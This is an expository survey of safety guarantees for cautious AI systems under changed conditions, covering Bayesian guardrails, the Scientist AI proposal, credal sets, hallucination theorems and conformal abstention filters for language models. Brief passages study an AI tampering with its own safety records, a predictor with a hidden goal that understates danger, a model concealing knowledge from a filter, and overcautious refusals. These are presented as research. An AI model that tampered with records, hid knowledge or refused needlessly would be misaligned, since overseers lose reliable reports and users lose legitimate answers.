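A change in conditions can also make the mentor's earlier answers wrong. Suppose the drug's manufacturer doubles its concentration and doctors switch to the reduced dose for readings between 60 and 80. The pump already has answers in that range, so it treats those patients as familiar and keeps giving the normal dose. With the 2025 settings for one measurement and a million cases, it consults the mentor on roughly 3% of patients, chosen at random, so about 30 affected patients would get the normal dose before the pump first consulted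 the mentor about one of them. The theorem does not cover this case because the mentor's policy has changed. The Bayesian methods allow policies and worlds that change over time, provided one of the models on the list already describes the change.

The doctors may also be slow to recognise that anything has changed. If they keep recommending the normal dose, asking them more often only reinforces the error. Similarly, Cohen and Hutter note that when a mentor watches a system and intervenes, a mentor who would never take a dangerous course of action may still fail to recognise it when a machine does. Their own agent avoids this problem by letting the mentor make the next decision. But the mentor may never have faced the situation before, and all the theorems assume that the mentor answers in time.

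In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) consider an agent with no mentor that can either follow an existing policy or abstain. Abstaining always gives zero reward and no information. The reward for acting is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative, and it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between inputs. The agent knows one input where the policy is beneficial. Their algorithm experiments only within a limited distance of that input, which caps the harm of each trial, and stops acting where the evidence shows that acting is harmful. If inputs are drawn independently from any fixed distribution, the algorithm's average regret approaches zero.

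They also prove that this cannot work if every input is too far from the familiar point. Suppose there are 1,000 cases, all at a distance of 1,000, and $L=1$. In one possible world, acting always gives a reward of 1, and in another it always loses 999. Never acting forgoes a total of 1,000 in the first world, while acting even once loses 999 in the second. Always abstaining is then the only safe course, provided that abstaining is harmless, which it is not for a pump already connected to a patient who needs the drug.

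## Can a Bayesian system with a broad prior stay cautious in a changed world?

A Bayesian system can stay cautious in a changed world if its prior allows for the change and it gives weight to unlikely possibilities. The prior assigns a probability to each world the system considers possible, and the system revises these probabilities as evidence arrives. Some of those worlds can include a new scanner next month or a new illness next year. The system can then infer whether conditions have changed instead of assuming that they stay the same.

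Suppose referral software learns the right answer after each patient. It is normally wrong 5% of the time, but would be wrong half the time after a certain change. Its prior gives each new patient a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the first after the change. After a long run of correct referrals, the software puts the probability that conditions have changed at about 0.1%. One error raises this to 2%, a second in a row to 18%, a third to 69% and a fourth to 96%. The software can therefore become more cautious gradually, without a separate alarm.

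### Merging with the truth

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that this kind of learning eventually succeeds under one condition. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) presents their theorem as a result about two people with different priors, whose beliefs merge if they agree on which events have probability zero. We can let the true world take the place of one of the two people. Let $\Pi$ be the system's distribution over everything that might happen and $\mu$ the true one. If every event that is possible under $\mu$ has a positive probability under $\Pi$, then with $\mu$-probability 1

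$$\sup_E\big|\Pi(E\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)-\mu(E\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)\big|\to 0 ,$$

where $E$ ranges over all future events, however distant. The condition, called absolute continuity, holds whenever the prior gives the true world some positive weight $w$, because then $\Pi(E)\ge w\,\mu(E)$ for every event.

*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that the condition is essentially necessary, and even a very broad prior can violate it. Suppose a coin is fair and the prior is spread evenly over every possible bias from 0 to 1. The long-run frequency of heads will be exactly 50%, but the prior gives this probability zero. The system's forecasts for the next toss still approach 50%, yet after any number of tosses it assigns 100% probability to the long-run frequency being some other number.

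*Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that, on its usual Bayesian reading, the theorem concerns only a Bayesian's beliefs, as Dawid's calibration theorem does. It also sets no deadline. The weight $w$ gives a more practical limit. Since $\Pi$ gives any sequence of outcomes at least $w$ times its true probability, taking logarithms yields

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log_2\frac{\mu(x_i\mid\text{past})}{\Pi(x_i\mid\text{past})}\le\log_2\frac1w .$$

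If $w$ is one in a million, the right side is about 20. So in a world where every outcome is certain, the system can give the actual outcome a probability of 50% or less at most 19 times. This holds however often conditions change, as long as the true world, with all its changes, has that weight.

But a single forecast can account for all the error the bound allows. The system could assign a 99.9999% probability to a drug being safe, the drug could turn out to be lethal, and the bound would still hold.

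### The most cautious plausible theory

A system can guard against such errors by considering the worst plausible theory instead of averaging across theories. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use this idea to derive upper bounds on the probability of harm, which a guardrail could use to block an AI system's proposed actions. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent uses similar reasoning to choose its own actions.

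The first bound assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution. For a proposed action, the guardrail multiplies each theory's current probability by the probability of harm under that theory, and picks the theory with the largest product. Suppose three theories have probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, and the risk of harm under them is 1%, 50% and 90%, respectively. The products are 0.9%, 4% and 1.8%, so the guardrail uses the second theory and treats the risk as 50%. The average risk over all three, weighted by their probabilities, would be only 6.7%.

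Let $\tau^*$ be the true theory, $\tilde\tau$ the chosen one, and $h$ the risk of harm under each. If the prior gives the true theory positive probability, its posterior probability (its probability given the data) eventually becomes the highest. From then on,

$$P(\tau^*)\,h(\tilde\tau)\ \ge\ P(\tilde\tau)\,h(\tilde\tau)\ \ge\ P(\tau^*)\,h(\tau^*),$$

so the estimated risk is at least as high as the true one. The first inequality holds because the true theory is now the most probable, and the second because $\tilde\tau$ has the largest product. However, the number of observations needed depends on the unknown truth, as with a "dishonest" confidence set.

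This version also assumes that no two theories give the same distribution of observations, so it does not cover the lung-scan example, in which the two worlds match on all the older data.

The second bound drops both assumptions. The observations may depend on each other and their distribution may change, as long as one of the theories describes the change. The reciprocal of the true theory's posterior probability never rises on average, so by Ville's inequality the posterior probability has at most a chance $\delta$ of ever falling below $\delta$ times the prior probability. If the prior is 1% and $\delta$ is 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that the true theory's posterior probability never falls below 0.05%.

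The guardrail can then keep the most probable theories by the same rule that Cohen and colleagues used for imitating a demonstrator, where a smaller $\alpha$ keeps more of them. If $\alpha$ is below $\delta$ times the prior probability of the truth, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$h(\tau^*)\le\max_{\tau\ \text{kept}}h(\tau)$$

at every step and for every proposed action. In the example, the guardrail must allow for theories with only about one part in 2,000 of the probability. If one of the two lung-scan worlds has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, it keeps both and blocks any discharge that would be dangerous in either.

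The same reasoning helps with a system that might tamper with its own safety records. One theory can define harm by what actually happens and another by what the records show. While the records are accurate, no evidence can distinguish the two. With a small enough $\alpha$, the guardrail is likely to keep both theories, so it can block the first act of tampering if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

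Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features count toward the reward. The reward is the number of listed features the arm has, plus random noise. The machine explodes if the reward exceeds a threshold, so the arms with the highest rewards are also the most dangerous. The 1,024 possible lists are equally probable at the start, so for $\delta=5\%$ the theorem requires $\alpha$ to be below about 0.00005.

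When $\alpha$ was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which led to few explosions but little reward. When $\alpha$ was close to one, the guardrail rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. For actions with a true risk of 50%, it usually underestimated the danger. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail based on the average risk, sometimes with less reward and more explosions. The theorem's protection thus meant giving up a great deal of reward, even in a small world where the true theory was certain to be on the list. Bengio and colleagues' first open problem is how to limit overcaution, since some simple theories might fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions.

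### The Scientist AI

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, apply Bayesian caution to a general question-answering system, the Scientist AI. Its predictor is a neural network that estimates the probability that a statement is true, given other statements. The developers first rewrite the training data to separate facts from claims. For example, "The Earth orbits the Sun" may stay as a fact, while an assertion from the Flat Earth Society is recorded as something the society said. The predictor has to explain why people write what they do, and one possible explanation for a claim is that it is true. The developers can then ask whether a claim is true, not just what a person would say.

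The training target is the posterior of an ideal Bayesian whose prior covers an enormous range of causal models, which are programs describing how some facts give rise to others. Let $p$ be this ideal posterior probability for a query and $q$ the predictor's answer. The predictor fails at level $\rho$ if

$$q>1-\tfrac{\rho}{2}\ \text{ and }\ p<1-\rho,\qquad\text{or}\qquad q<\tfrac{\rho}{2}\ \text{ and }\ p>\rho .$$

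For $\rho=0.1$, the predictor fails when it is more than 95% confident of something to which the posterior gives a probability below 90%. It has "$\rho$-epistemic caution" if the share of queries in use on which it fails this way approaches zero as training uses more computing power.

The proof that it has this property is short.

1. Whenever the predictor fails, $q$ and $p$ differ by more than $\rho/2$.
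2. By assumption, there is a tolerance $\delta_t$ that shrinks to zero during training, and the share of queries in use on which $q$ and $p$ differ by more than $\delta_t$ also shrinks to zero.
3. Once $\delta_t$ is below $\rho/2$, every failure is one of those queries, so the share of failures shrinks to zero too.

The argument depends almost entirely on step 2, which assumes that the predictor becomes accurate on the queries it will receive in use. A shift in conditions puts that assumption in doubt. Suppose one kind of query makes up 1 in 100,000 queries in training but 1 in 10 in use. Getting all of them wrong would add only 0.001 percentage points to the predictor's error rate in training, but 10 points in use. A predictor at the exact minimum of the training objective would match the posterior on every query, but no finite training run is guaranteed to reach that minimum.

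A predictor that answers 50% to every query also never fails this test of caution, just as a system that always abstains never errs. Its answers carry no information, yet the assumption in step 2 rules it out only where the posterior itself is far from 50%.

### Honest about the posterior

Whether we should trust the posterior also depends on two premises that the proof doesn't use. One is that some causal model in the class is correct. Bengio and colleagues defend this by arguing that programs of unlimited length can express every known scientific model.

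The other is that every future event has the same causal mechanism as some past event. Circumstances may change while the laws behind them stay the same. When a manufacturer doubles the concentration of a drug, for example, the effect of each milligram stays the same, and a model that includes the concentration can calculate the new dose. But the past event may never have been recorded, so the data may contain little information about the mechanism.

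Even if both premises hold, the posterior can be badly wrong for a long time. Suppose the prior gives 99% probability to a world where patients with the new lung signs can safely go home, and 1% to a world where they all need a hospital bed. The older scans fit both worlds equally well, so the posterior for the first world is also 99%. A predictor that reports 99% meets the definition of epistemic caution, even if all these patients actually need a bed.

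Bengio and colleagues accept this. They use "honest" to mean calibrated, fair and non-strategic, and say that the posterior can be wrong because of a bad prior, too little data or a faulty class of models. Their guarantee is close to one of candour, but its standard is the answers an ideal Bayesian would give rather than what the network itself has computed.

That difference leads to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report what it has learned internally when nobody can check the answer. The Scientist AI's design addresses part of this problem by making the predictor express its hidden explanations as sentences, each with a probability that feeds into the final answer. Bengio and colleagues say that this is not a full solution, because some internal representations may have no verbal form. Their definition of caution also does not forbid the network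 from computing something without reporting it.

Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, argues that this one-sided honesty is enough for safety. With enough data and computing power, people could trust the system when it is confident and refrain from an action when it is unsure whether the action is harmful. He concedes that he cannot completely rule out that the meaning of the hidden sentences drifts away from ordinary language. His argument works where refraining is safe, but it is less reassuring for a drug pump that must give some dose. It also sets no limit on how often the system will be unsure.

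The 2026 paper's main theorem concerns a different danger, that training accidentally produces a predictor with a hidden goal. To cause a serious disaster, such a predictor would have to underestimate the danger on many queries in a coordinated way. The theorem shows that the probability of getting such a predictor is at most the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar training loss, and the largest factor by which training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers are small, but say neither can be computed in practice.

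They illustrate the first number with a chatbot that gradually harms 100 users over 100 turns of conversation each. If 1% of predictors would miss the danger at any given turn, and misses were independent, only one predictor in $10^{20{,}000}$ would miss it at all 10,000 turns. The theorem does not assume independence, and real errors often have a common cause, as they did in the retinal software.

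The theorem does not cover harm from honest mistakes, which are the main concern when conditions change. LawZero, the nonprofit behind the Scientist AI, describes the argument in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) as "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee".

### When every theory is wrong

A Bayesian system whose theories are all false can become extremely confident in one of them. In an example from the 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues, a coin is fair but the system considers only two biased coins, one favouring heads and the other tails by the same amount. Suppose the first lands heads 70% of the time and the second 30%. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the heads-favouring coin by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3. Starting from even odds, after 55 heads and 45 tails, an unremarkable result for a fair coin, the odds are about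 4,800 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If the tosses continue forever, the system will keep swinging between near-certainty in one false theory and near-certainty in the other.

More data can also make matters worse in ordinary statistical models. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) fitted straight-line relationships with a standard model that assumes random errors are equally large everywhere, but the size of the errors in their data varied. As the sample grew, the posterior weight shifted to more and more complicated models.

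Their remedy, SafeBayes, makes the system learn more slowly by raising the likelihood to a power $\eta$:

$$P(\tau\mid\text{data})\ \propto\ P(\tau)\,P(\text{data}\mid\tau)^{\eta}.$$

With $\eta=0.1$, the odds in the coin example would be only 7 to 3. SafeBayes chooses $\eta$ from the data, and Grünwald and van Ommen found the results encouraging. But it can respond only to a bad fit with data it has already seen. If every theory fits the old scans and none describes the new illness, nothing in the old data would lead SafeBayes to lower $\eta$.

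A partial reply is that a system can forecast well even if its prior contains no true theory. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats theories as experts and points out that a Bayesian's total loss exceeds any expert's by at most a fixed amount, whether or not any expert is right. This limit is again $\log_2(1/w)$, where $w$ is the expert's prior weight. So if some theory forecasts well throughout the change, the system will soon do nearly as well. The same reasoning doesn't apply to actions, for which the known optimality results require the true environment to be in the prior, since a theory that forecasts everyday events well may be wrong about the one action that matters.

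Developers could broaden the prior further, for example by including every computer program and halving a program's weight for each additional bit of length. But if the true theory takes 100 bits to write down, its prior probability is about $8\times10^{-31}$. For the second harm bound to hold with 95% probability, the guardrail would have to take into account theories with only about $4\times10^{-32}$ of the total probability. A broader prior is more likely to include the true theory, but it also includes more theories that could cause false alarms.

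A broad prior also makes exact calculation intractable, as with Cohen and Hutter's agent, and the 2024 paper notes that finding the cautious theories is much harder than approximating the posterior. The 2026 paper proposes estimating the posterior with neural networks and adding a safety margin. If the estimate is known to be within two percentage points of the posterior, requiring it to be below 3% enforces a 5% limit on risk. But the paper leaves measuring this error to future work, and the network may itself be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs.

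### Sets of probabilities

Some researchers replace the single prior with a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions, and choose the action with the best worst-case expected result across the set.

Suppose wrongly sending a patient home carries a loss of 10, an unnecessary admission a loss of 1, and a second opinion, which always finds the right answer, a loss of 0.7. The table compares a system that estimates the chance of needing a bed at exactly 5% with one that gives only a range of 1% to 40%.

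| Action | Expected cost at 5% | Worst expected cost from 1% to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Send home | 0.50 | 4.00 |
| Admit | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Second opinion | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The first system sends the patient home, and the second refers the patient for another opinion. If the true chance is 1%, sending everyone home would give an average loss of 0.10 per patient, so the second system's loss is seven times as large as necessary.

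If the set of priors is too large, the system will never learn. Suppose there are two possible worlds and the evidence favours the first by 1,000 to 1. If the prior probabilities of the first world range from 10% to 90%, the posterior probabilities range from 99.1% to 99.99%. But if the set contains every prior strictly between 0 and 1, the posteriors still fill that whole range after any amount of such evidence, because for every posterior there is some prior that leads to it.

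Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author writing as Diffractor introduced in 2020, builds a theory of learning on credal sets. Each hypothesis is a set of distributions, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, a hypothesis may specify that it rains on every even-numbered day but nothing about the odd-numbered days. An ordinary Bayesian would need a hypothesis with the right probabilities for all days, whereas infra-Bayesianism only requires the true world to be compatible with one of its hypotheses. This is still an assumption, but a weaker one than realizability in the usual sense.

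Kosoy proved guarantees of this kind in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). Each round, the agent chooses one of several options, and an adversary picks the distribution of the outcome from a credal set attached to that option. The agent doesn't know the sets, only a class of hypotheses about them. Regret is how far the agent's reward falls short of the best worst-case reward it could have secured if it had known the sets. In one special case with $D$ dimensions, regret over $N$ rounds is at most of order $D^2\sqrt N$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For three dimensions and a million rounds, that is 9,000, or 0.009 per round. Another known method achieves 3,000.

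Comparing the agent with the best worst-case choice makes this guarantee possible, but also weakens it. Suppose one option has an expected reward of anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9 and another always gives 0.4. The second option has the better worst case. If the first actually gives 0.9 every time, an agent that always takes the second misses more than half the available reward but still has no regret by this measure.

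Kosoy leaves open when such algorithms can run efficiently and how to extend the results to reinforcement learning. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) takes up the second question and claims an advantage over classical RL in the worst case, which these agents are designed for.

A hypothesis that includes no predictions about the new lung signs is compatible with both original worlds. With the costs above, an infra-Bayesian agent would seek a second opinion for every patient with those signs until the answers ruled out one of the worlds.

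## What do these guarantees amount to for language models?

For language models, these guarantees usually limit how many errors get past an external filter. The filter compares a confidence score with a threshold and replaces low-scoring answers with "I don't know". The limit holds on average, either over questions like those used to set the threshold or, if users keep rating the answers, over a long run of questions. Either way, the error rate can still be high on a new kind of question, and the model itself need not recognise what it doesn't know.

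### Errors in an unchanging world

Language models produce plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations, even when conditions stay the same. Developers first train a base model to imitate a huge body of text, then train it further to act as an assistant. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved that a base model that imitates well must hallucinate about some facts, even if its training text contains no errors.

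Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts that no rule predicts, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday. Suppose the training text consists of $n$ independent documents with one such fact each. The number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by $n$, is a good estimate of the chance that the next document will contain a new fact. If this share, $\widehat{MF}$, is one half, about half of future lunches will be new. A calibrated model, in their sense, gives new facts about as much probability as they have in reality. But it cannot tell the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. If unseen statements are equally likely to be true on average, then with probability at least 99%

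$$\text{hallucination rate}\ \ge\ \widehat{MF}-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n}.$$

With a million documents, a million possible falsehoods for each fact and $\widehat{MF}=50\%$, a perfectly calibrated model gets at least 49% of these facts wrong. The theorem gives no reason to expect errors in arithmetic or in facts that appear repeatedly in the text. Titles of books and articles usually appear many times, so invented references probably have other causes.

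The formula predicts a particular model's error rate poorly. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports that the coefficients vary widely between models and datasets when researchers treat the bound as an equation. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a version with weaker assumptions guarantees nothing once the training text is large enough.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". They compare generating statements with judging them. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible errors. We test the model as a judge on a mixture in which half the statements come from the training distribution, which is free of errors, and half are random members of $E$. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. If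 it misjudges a share $m$ of the mixture, the model's own error rate satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}\ \ge\ 2m-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta ,$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to the accepted statements.

1. Twice $m$ equals the training probability of the valid statements that the judge rejects, plus the share of $E$ that it accepts.
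2. The model gives each accepted error a probability above $1/|E|$. It therefore generates accepted errors at least as often as the share of $E$ that the judge accepts.
3. The model's total probability for rejected statements is within $\delta$ of the training probability. At most $|V|/|E|$ of it belongs to valid statements, since each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, and the rest belongs to errors.
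4. Adding these up gives $2m\le\mathrm{err}+|V|/|E|+\delta$.

A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will generate false ones if it imitates its training text closely. Suppose the training data contain a billion answers about birthdays, and 20% of them concern a person whose birthday appears only once. The version of the theorem for arbitrary facts then implies that a calibrated base model gets at least about 19% of birthday questions wrong.

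Neither theorem shows that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, uses a calculator for arithmetic and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It makes no errors. This is possible because it doesn't imitate the text, so its $\delta$ is large. It is badly calibrated as a model of what people write, but it is certain only when it is right. Developers can likewise train an assistant to abstain where a base model would make up a birthday.

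### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist through the later training partly because of how developers grade their models. On most tests, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer or an "I don't know" scores 0, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

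They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the instructions for each question. A right answer would score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-t/(1-t)$. Answering with a probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p>t$. For $t=0.9$ the penalty is 9, so a model that is 80% sure expects to lose a point by answering. This is Chow's rule for abstention in the form of an exam.

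The argument shows which behaviour the usual grading rewards, but not how much of the hallucination in current models comes from grading. Measuring that would require experiments that change only the grading during training. Better grading also helps only to the extent that the model's confidence is accurate. If a shift leaves a model 95% sure of a false answer, the model will still give that answer when the confidence threshold is $t=0.9$.

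Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Know Your Limits: A Survey of Abstention in Large Language Models*, describe conflicting evidence on whether a model trained to abstain in one domain will also abstain in others. They also cite two studies in which training models to abstain led them to refuse more questions that they should have answered. Methods that reward a model both for answering what it knows and for declining what it doesn't can reduce these mistaken refusals.

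AbstentionBench, which Polina Kirichenko and colleagues released in 2025, tests whether language models decline to answer when they should. Its 20 datasets include questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing information. Among the 20 models tested, larger ones did little better than smaller ones, and training for step-by-step reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average. Developers have since replaced most of those models, so the results are weak evidence about the best current ones.

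### A filter around the model

Conformal abstention leaves the model unchanged and shows only the answers that score above a threshold. The score can be the probability the model gave to the words it generated, or it can be self-consistency, which measures how well several sampled answers to the same question agree in meaning. Developers use labelled questions to set the threshold so that few of the answers above it are wrong.

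Developers often certify the threshold with a procedure called Learn-then-Test. Before looking at the certification data, they list candidate thresholds from strict to permissive. They test each in turn, computing an upper bound on its error rate among answered questions, and stop at the first one whose bound exceeds the target. They use the last threshold that passed, or have the model abstain on every question if none did. Geifman and El-Yaniv had to divide their permitted chance of failure among all the thresholds they tried. That isn't necessary here, because the procedure can choose a bad threshold only if it wrongly passes the first bad one on the list, and the chance of that is at most $\delta$.

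Low error targets require many labelled answers. For a 5% target with $\delta=10\%$, a threshold needs at least 45 labelled answers to pass, even if all of them are correct, because $0.95^{45}$ is just under 0.1.

Long answers need a different treatment because a biography, for example, may contain nine true claims and one false one. In 2024, Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed a conformal factuality filter, which splits a response into claims, scores each one and deletes those that score below a threshold. For every calibration response, developers find the lowest threshold that would have removed all the false claims. They then set the filter's threshold at a high quantile of these values, as in split conformal prediction. With a 90% target, the chance that a filtered response contains no false claim is at least 90%. This is stricter than 90% accuracy per claim, because ten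 independent claims that are each 95% likely to be true are all true only about 60% of the time. An empty response also satisfies the guarantee, so the filter's usefulness also depends on how much text it keeps.

Both guarantees hold on average over new questions exchangeable with the calibration questions. For a hospital scanner, developers can at least sample next month's patients. A general chatbot has no natural population of questions to sample, since people use it for homework, tax advice and computer code in proportions that change with the news and the product. A threshold certified on trivia questions comes with no guarantee for tax advice, even if the model is unchanged.

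Labeling answers as right or wrong is also difficult, because a question may have many right answers and checking a long one takes an expert. Researchers therefore often use another language model as the grader, and the guarantee then applies to the share of answers the grader marks wrong, which may differ from the true error rate. If the grader accepts half of all wrong answers and never rejects a right one, a measured error rate of 10% means a true rate of 20%.

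### Nine kinds of shift

Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested certified abstention under shift on language models that choose from a list of options in *SHIFT-JEV*. They trained and calibrated two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, on four familiar tasks, including sorting news stories by topic and answering science questions. Some of the thresholds they compared also used calibration data from two other tasks, which stood in for unknown shifts.

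They then tested the models in nine shifted environments. Three covered new subjects: bank customers' requests with 77 possible meanings, financial tweets with 20 topics, and exam questions from many fields. Two changed how often each news topic occurred. In another, half the requests matched none of the named options, so the right choice for those was "none of the above". The last three used familiar questions but reordered the options, reworded them or added a near-duplicate of one. Training each model three times gave 27 tests per model. The table shows the results for a target of at most 10% errors among answered questions, with answer and error rates averaged over the nine environments.

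| Method | Answer rate, 0.6B | Error rate, 0.6B | Tests above target, 0.6B | Answer rate, 4B | Error rate, 4B | Tests above target, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified threshold on the highest probability | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 |
| Certified threshold on a learned uncertainty score | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 |
| Full SHIFT-JEV method | 33.3% | 5.2% | 4 | 60.1% | 6.2% | 6 |
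| Conformal prediction sets, answering if one option remains | 53.6% | 24.5% | 14 | 73.8% | 12.1% | 9 |

The learned score combines several signs of uncertainty, including the number of options and how far the best option leads the second. It probably does better because the same top probability indicates a different level of uncertainty with 4 options than with 77. Prediction sets did worst on both models because their guarantee limits the error rate across all questions together, so errors can concentrate among the questions where only one option remains in the set.

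The full method also estimates which known kind of data each question resembles and chooses a threshold to match, but this made little difference. Using the stricter of the familiar and stand-in thresholds for every question led to the fewest violations, three on the smaller model and two on the larger. Saeed and colleagues noticed this only after seeing the results, so they treat it as a finding others still need to confirm.

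With a 5% target, the full method had no violations on either model, but it answered none of the shifted questions on the smaller model and 1.4% on the larger. On these questions it behaved almost like a system that always abstains, which would also have no violations.

Under some shifts, no threshold could keep errors down without abstaining on nearly everything. On the bank requests and financial tweets, 30% to 60% of the smaller model's answers were wrong even among the 5% in which it was most confident. In a separate test, the researchers removed the correct option from familiar questions, so that every possible answer was wrong. The full method still answered about 60% of these questions on each model. On the larger one, it abstained on 14%, 38% or 72% of them, depending on the training run.

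Monitoring helped with some shifts. When some options became the right answer more often than before, detectors based on confidence or on the inputs missed almost all of these changes, because each question still resembled earlier ones. A test that checked whether the model was choosing each option as often as before detected 95% of the changes on the smaller model and 99% on the larger. Switching to a stricter threshold after an alarm was less reliable. On exam questions, where the models were often wrong with high confidence, it cut the share of question streams above the target from 98% to 44% on the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% on the larger.

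These models have up to four billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems. The larger of the two often did better, so the numbers may not carry over to frontier models. But Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for unseen shifts, and that limit doesn't depend on a model's size.

### A new model needs a new threshold

Developers often retrain or replace language models, and each change can alter the scores. The guarantee for a threshold certified for the old model then doesn't apply to the new one, even if users keep asking the same questions.

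Saeed and colleagues tested recertification after updating their models on several new tasks in turn, using 160 labelled questions for each task. On requests that might match none of the named options, the smaller model answered 44.5% with a 4.5% error rate. Under the old threshold it had answered none. Elsewhere the results were poor. On its original tasks, the smaller model answered 64.5% of questions with an 11.6% error rate, above the 10% target. It answered only 1.2% of the financial tweets and got 40% of those wrong, and it answered none of the bank requests. These figures come from a single training run, and the 40% is two errors in five answers. Still, developers who update their models often must either label more questions each time or accept weak certificates.

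### Learning from thumbs up and thumbs down

An online filter can keep adjusting its threshold after the questions or the model change. Adaptive conformal inference needs the correct answer to every case, but chatbot users at most rate the answers they see. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) introduces ExAUL, which needs only a thumbs up or thumbs down on each answer given.

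For each question, ExAUL draws a threshold at random from a list of 1,000, favouring those that have done well so far. If an answer has a confidence score of 0.7 and the chosen threshold is 0.6, the user sees the answer and rates it. Every threshold up to 0.7 would have shown the same answer, so ExAUL can update all of them with that one rating. If the chosen threshold is 0.8, ExAUL abstains and learns only that every threshold above 0.7 would also have led it to abstain. Sharing feedback across thresholds lets the method learn almost as fast as if it were given every correct answer.

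Its guarantee follows from a simple comparison. In slightly simplified form, a right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1 and an abstention costs $\alpha$, the permitted error rate. One threshold on the list is so high that the filter never answers, which costs $\alpha T$ over $T$ questions. If ExAUL answers $N$ questions and gets $W$ wrong, its cost is $W+\alpha(T-N)$. If its regret against the best fixed threshold is $R$, then

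$$W+\alpha(T-N)\le\alpha T+R,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad W\le\alpha N+R .$$

Lee and colleagues prove that $R$ grows only about as fast as $\sqrt T$, even if someone chooses each question after studying all the previous ones. (The actual method adds a small penalty for abstaining, to discourage needless abstentions.) But the bound is loose at first. With a 10% target and 30,000 questions, their theorem guarantees with 95% confidence only that excess errors occur on no more than about 7% of all questions. If ExAUL answers half the questions, up to 24% of its answers could be wrong.

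In practice, ExAUL did much better than that. The researchers tested it with GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on two question sets, TriviaQA and the harder Natural Questions. In streams of 30,000 questions, they switched between the sets either once, every 3,000 questions, or gradually. After a switch to the harder set, the error rate jumped for a version without shared feedback, but ExAUL kept its own under control. They also varied the share of harder questions in streams of 60,000. The table gives GPT-5.4's error rate among answered questions for a 10% target.

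| Share of harder questions | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sets mixed throughout | 7.0% | 8.7% | 10.5% | 13.8% |
| Easier set first, then harder set | 7.2% | 8.3% | 9.3% | 11.1% |

Llama's rates were within 1.5 percentage points of these. Whatever the mixture, the error rate stayed between 16% and 21% on Natural Questions and between 5% and 7% on TriviaQA. A user who asked only questions like those in Natural Questions, the harder set, would therefore get wrong answers far more often than the target rate, even when the overall average was on target.

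Lee and colleagues also simulated a hostile user. They showed GPT-5.4-mini which questions the filter had answered and had it choose new ones to make the filter fail. It began with hard questions, which made the filter abstain more often, then mixed in easy questions on which the model had low confidence. Over 15,000 questions, the error rate stayed below the 20% target. This is encouraging, but the simulated user was not given the algorithm or the scores, and a user with that information might do more damage.

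The ratings in these experiments came from language models. The one that graded the two question sets agreed with human judges on 91.69% of about 4,300 answers, so it disagreed on more than 8%, which is close to the error rate the filter was supposed to enforce. Real users may be worse graders, because people usually ask questions whose answers they don't know. If they give a thumbs up to convincing falsehoods, the filter learns to show more of them.

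### Whose ignorance is it?

When such a filter outputs "I don't know", it has usually suppressed an answer the model produced. The guarantee concerns the threshold and holds for any confidence score, even one unrelated to what the model knows. When Lee and colleagues replaced the score with a random number on half of all questions, ExAUL still brought the error rate towards its target by abstaining more. A model that hid its knowledge could get the same scores as one that had none, and the filter would then treat them alike.

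Developers can try to train a model directly to be candid about what it does not know, as the Scientist AI proposal does with its predictor. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies in which researchers could detect hallucinations from a model's internal activity, its probabilities or its answers to further questions. So a model often contains useful information about its errors, but may not use it when answering.

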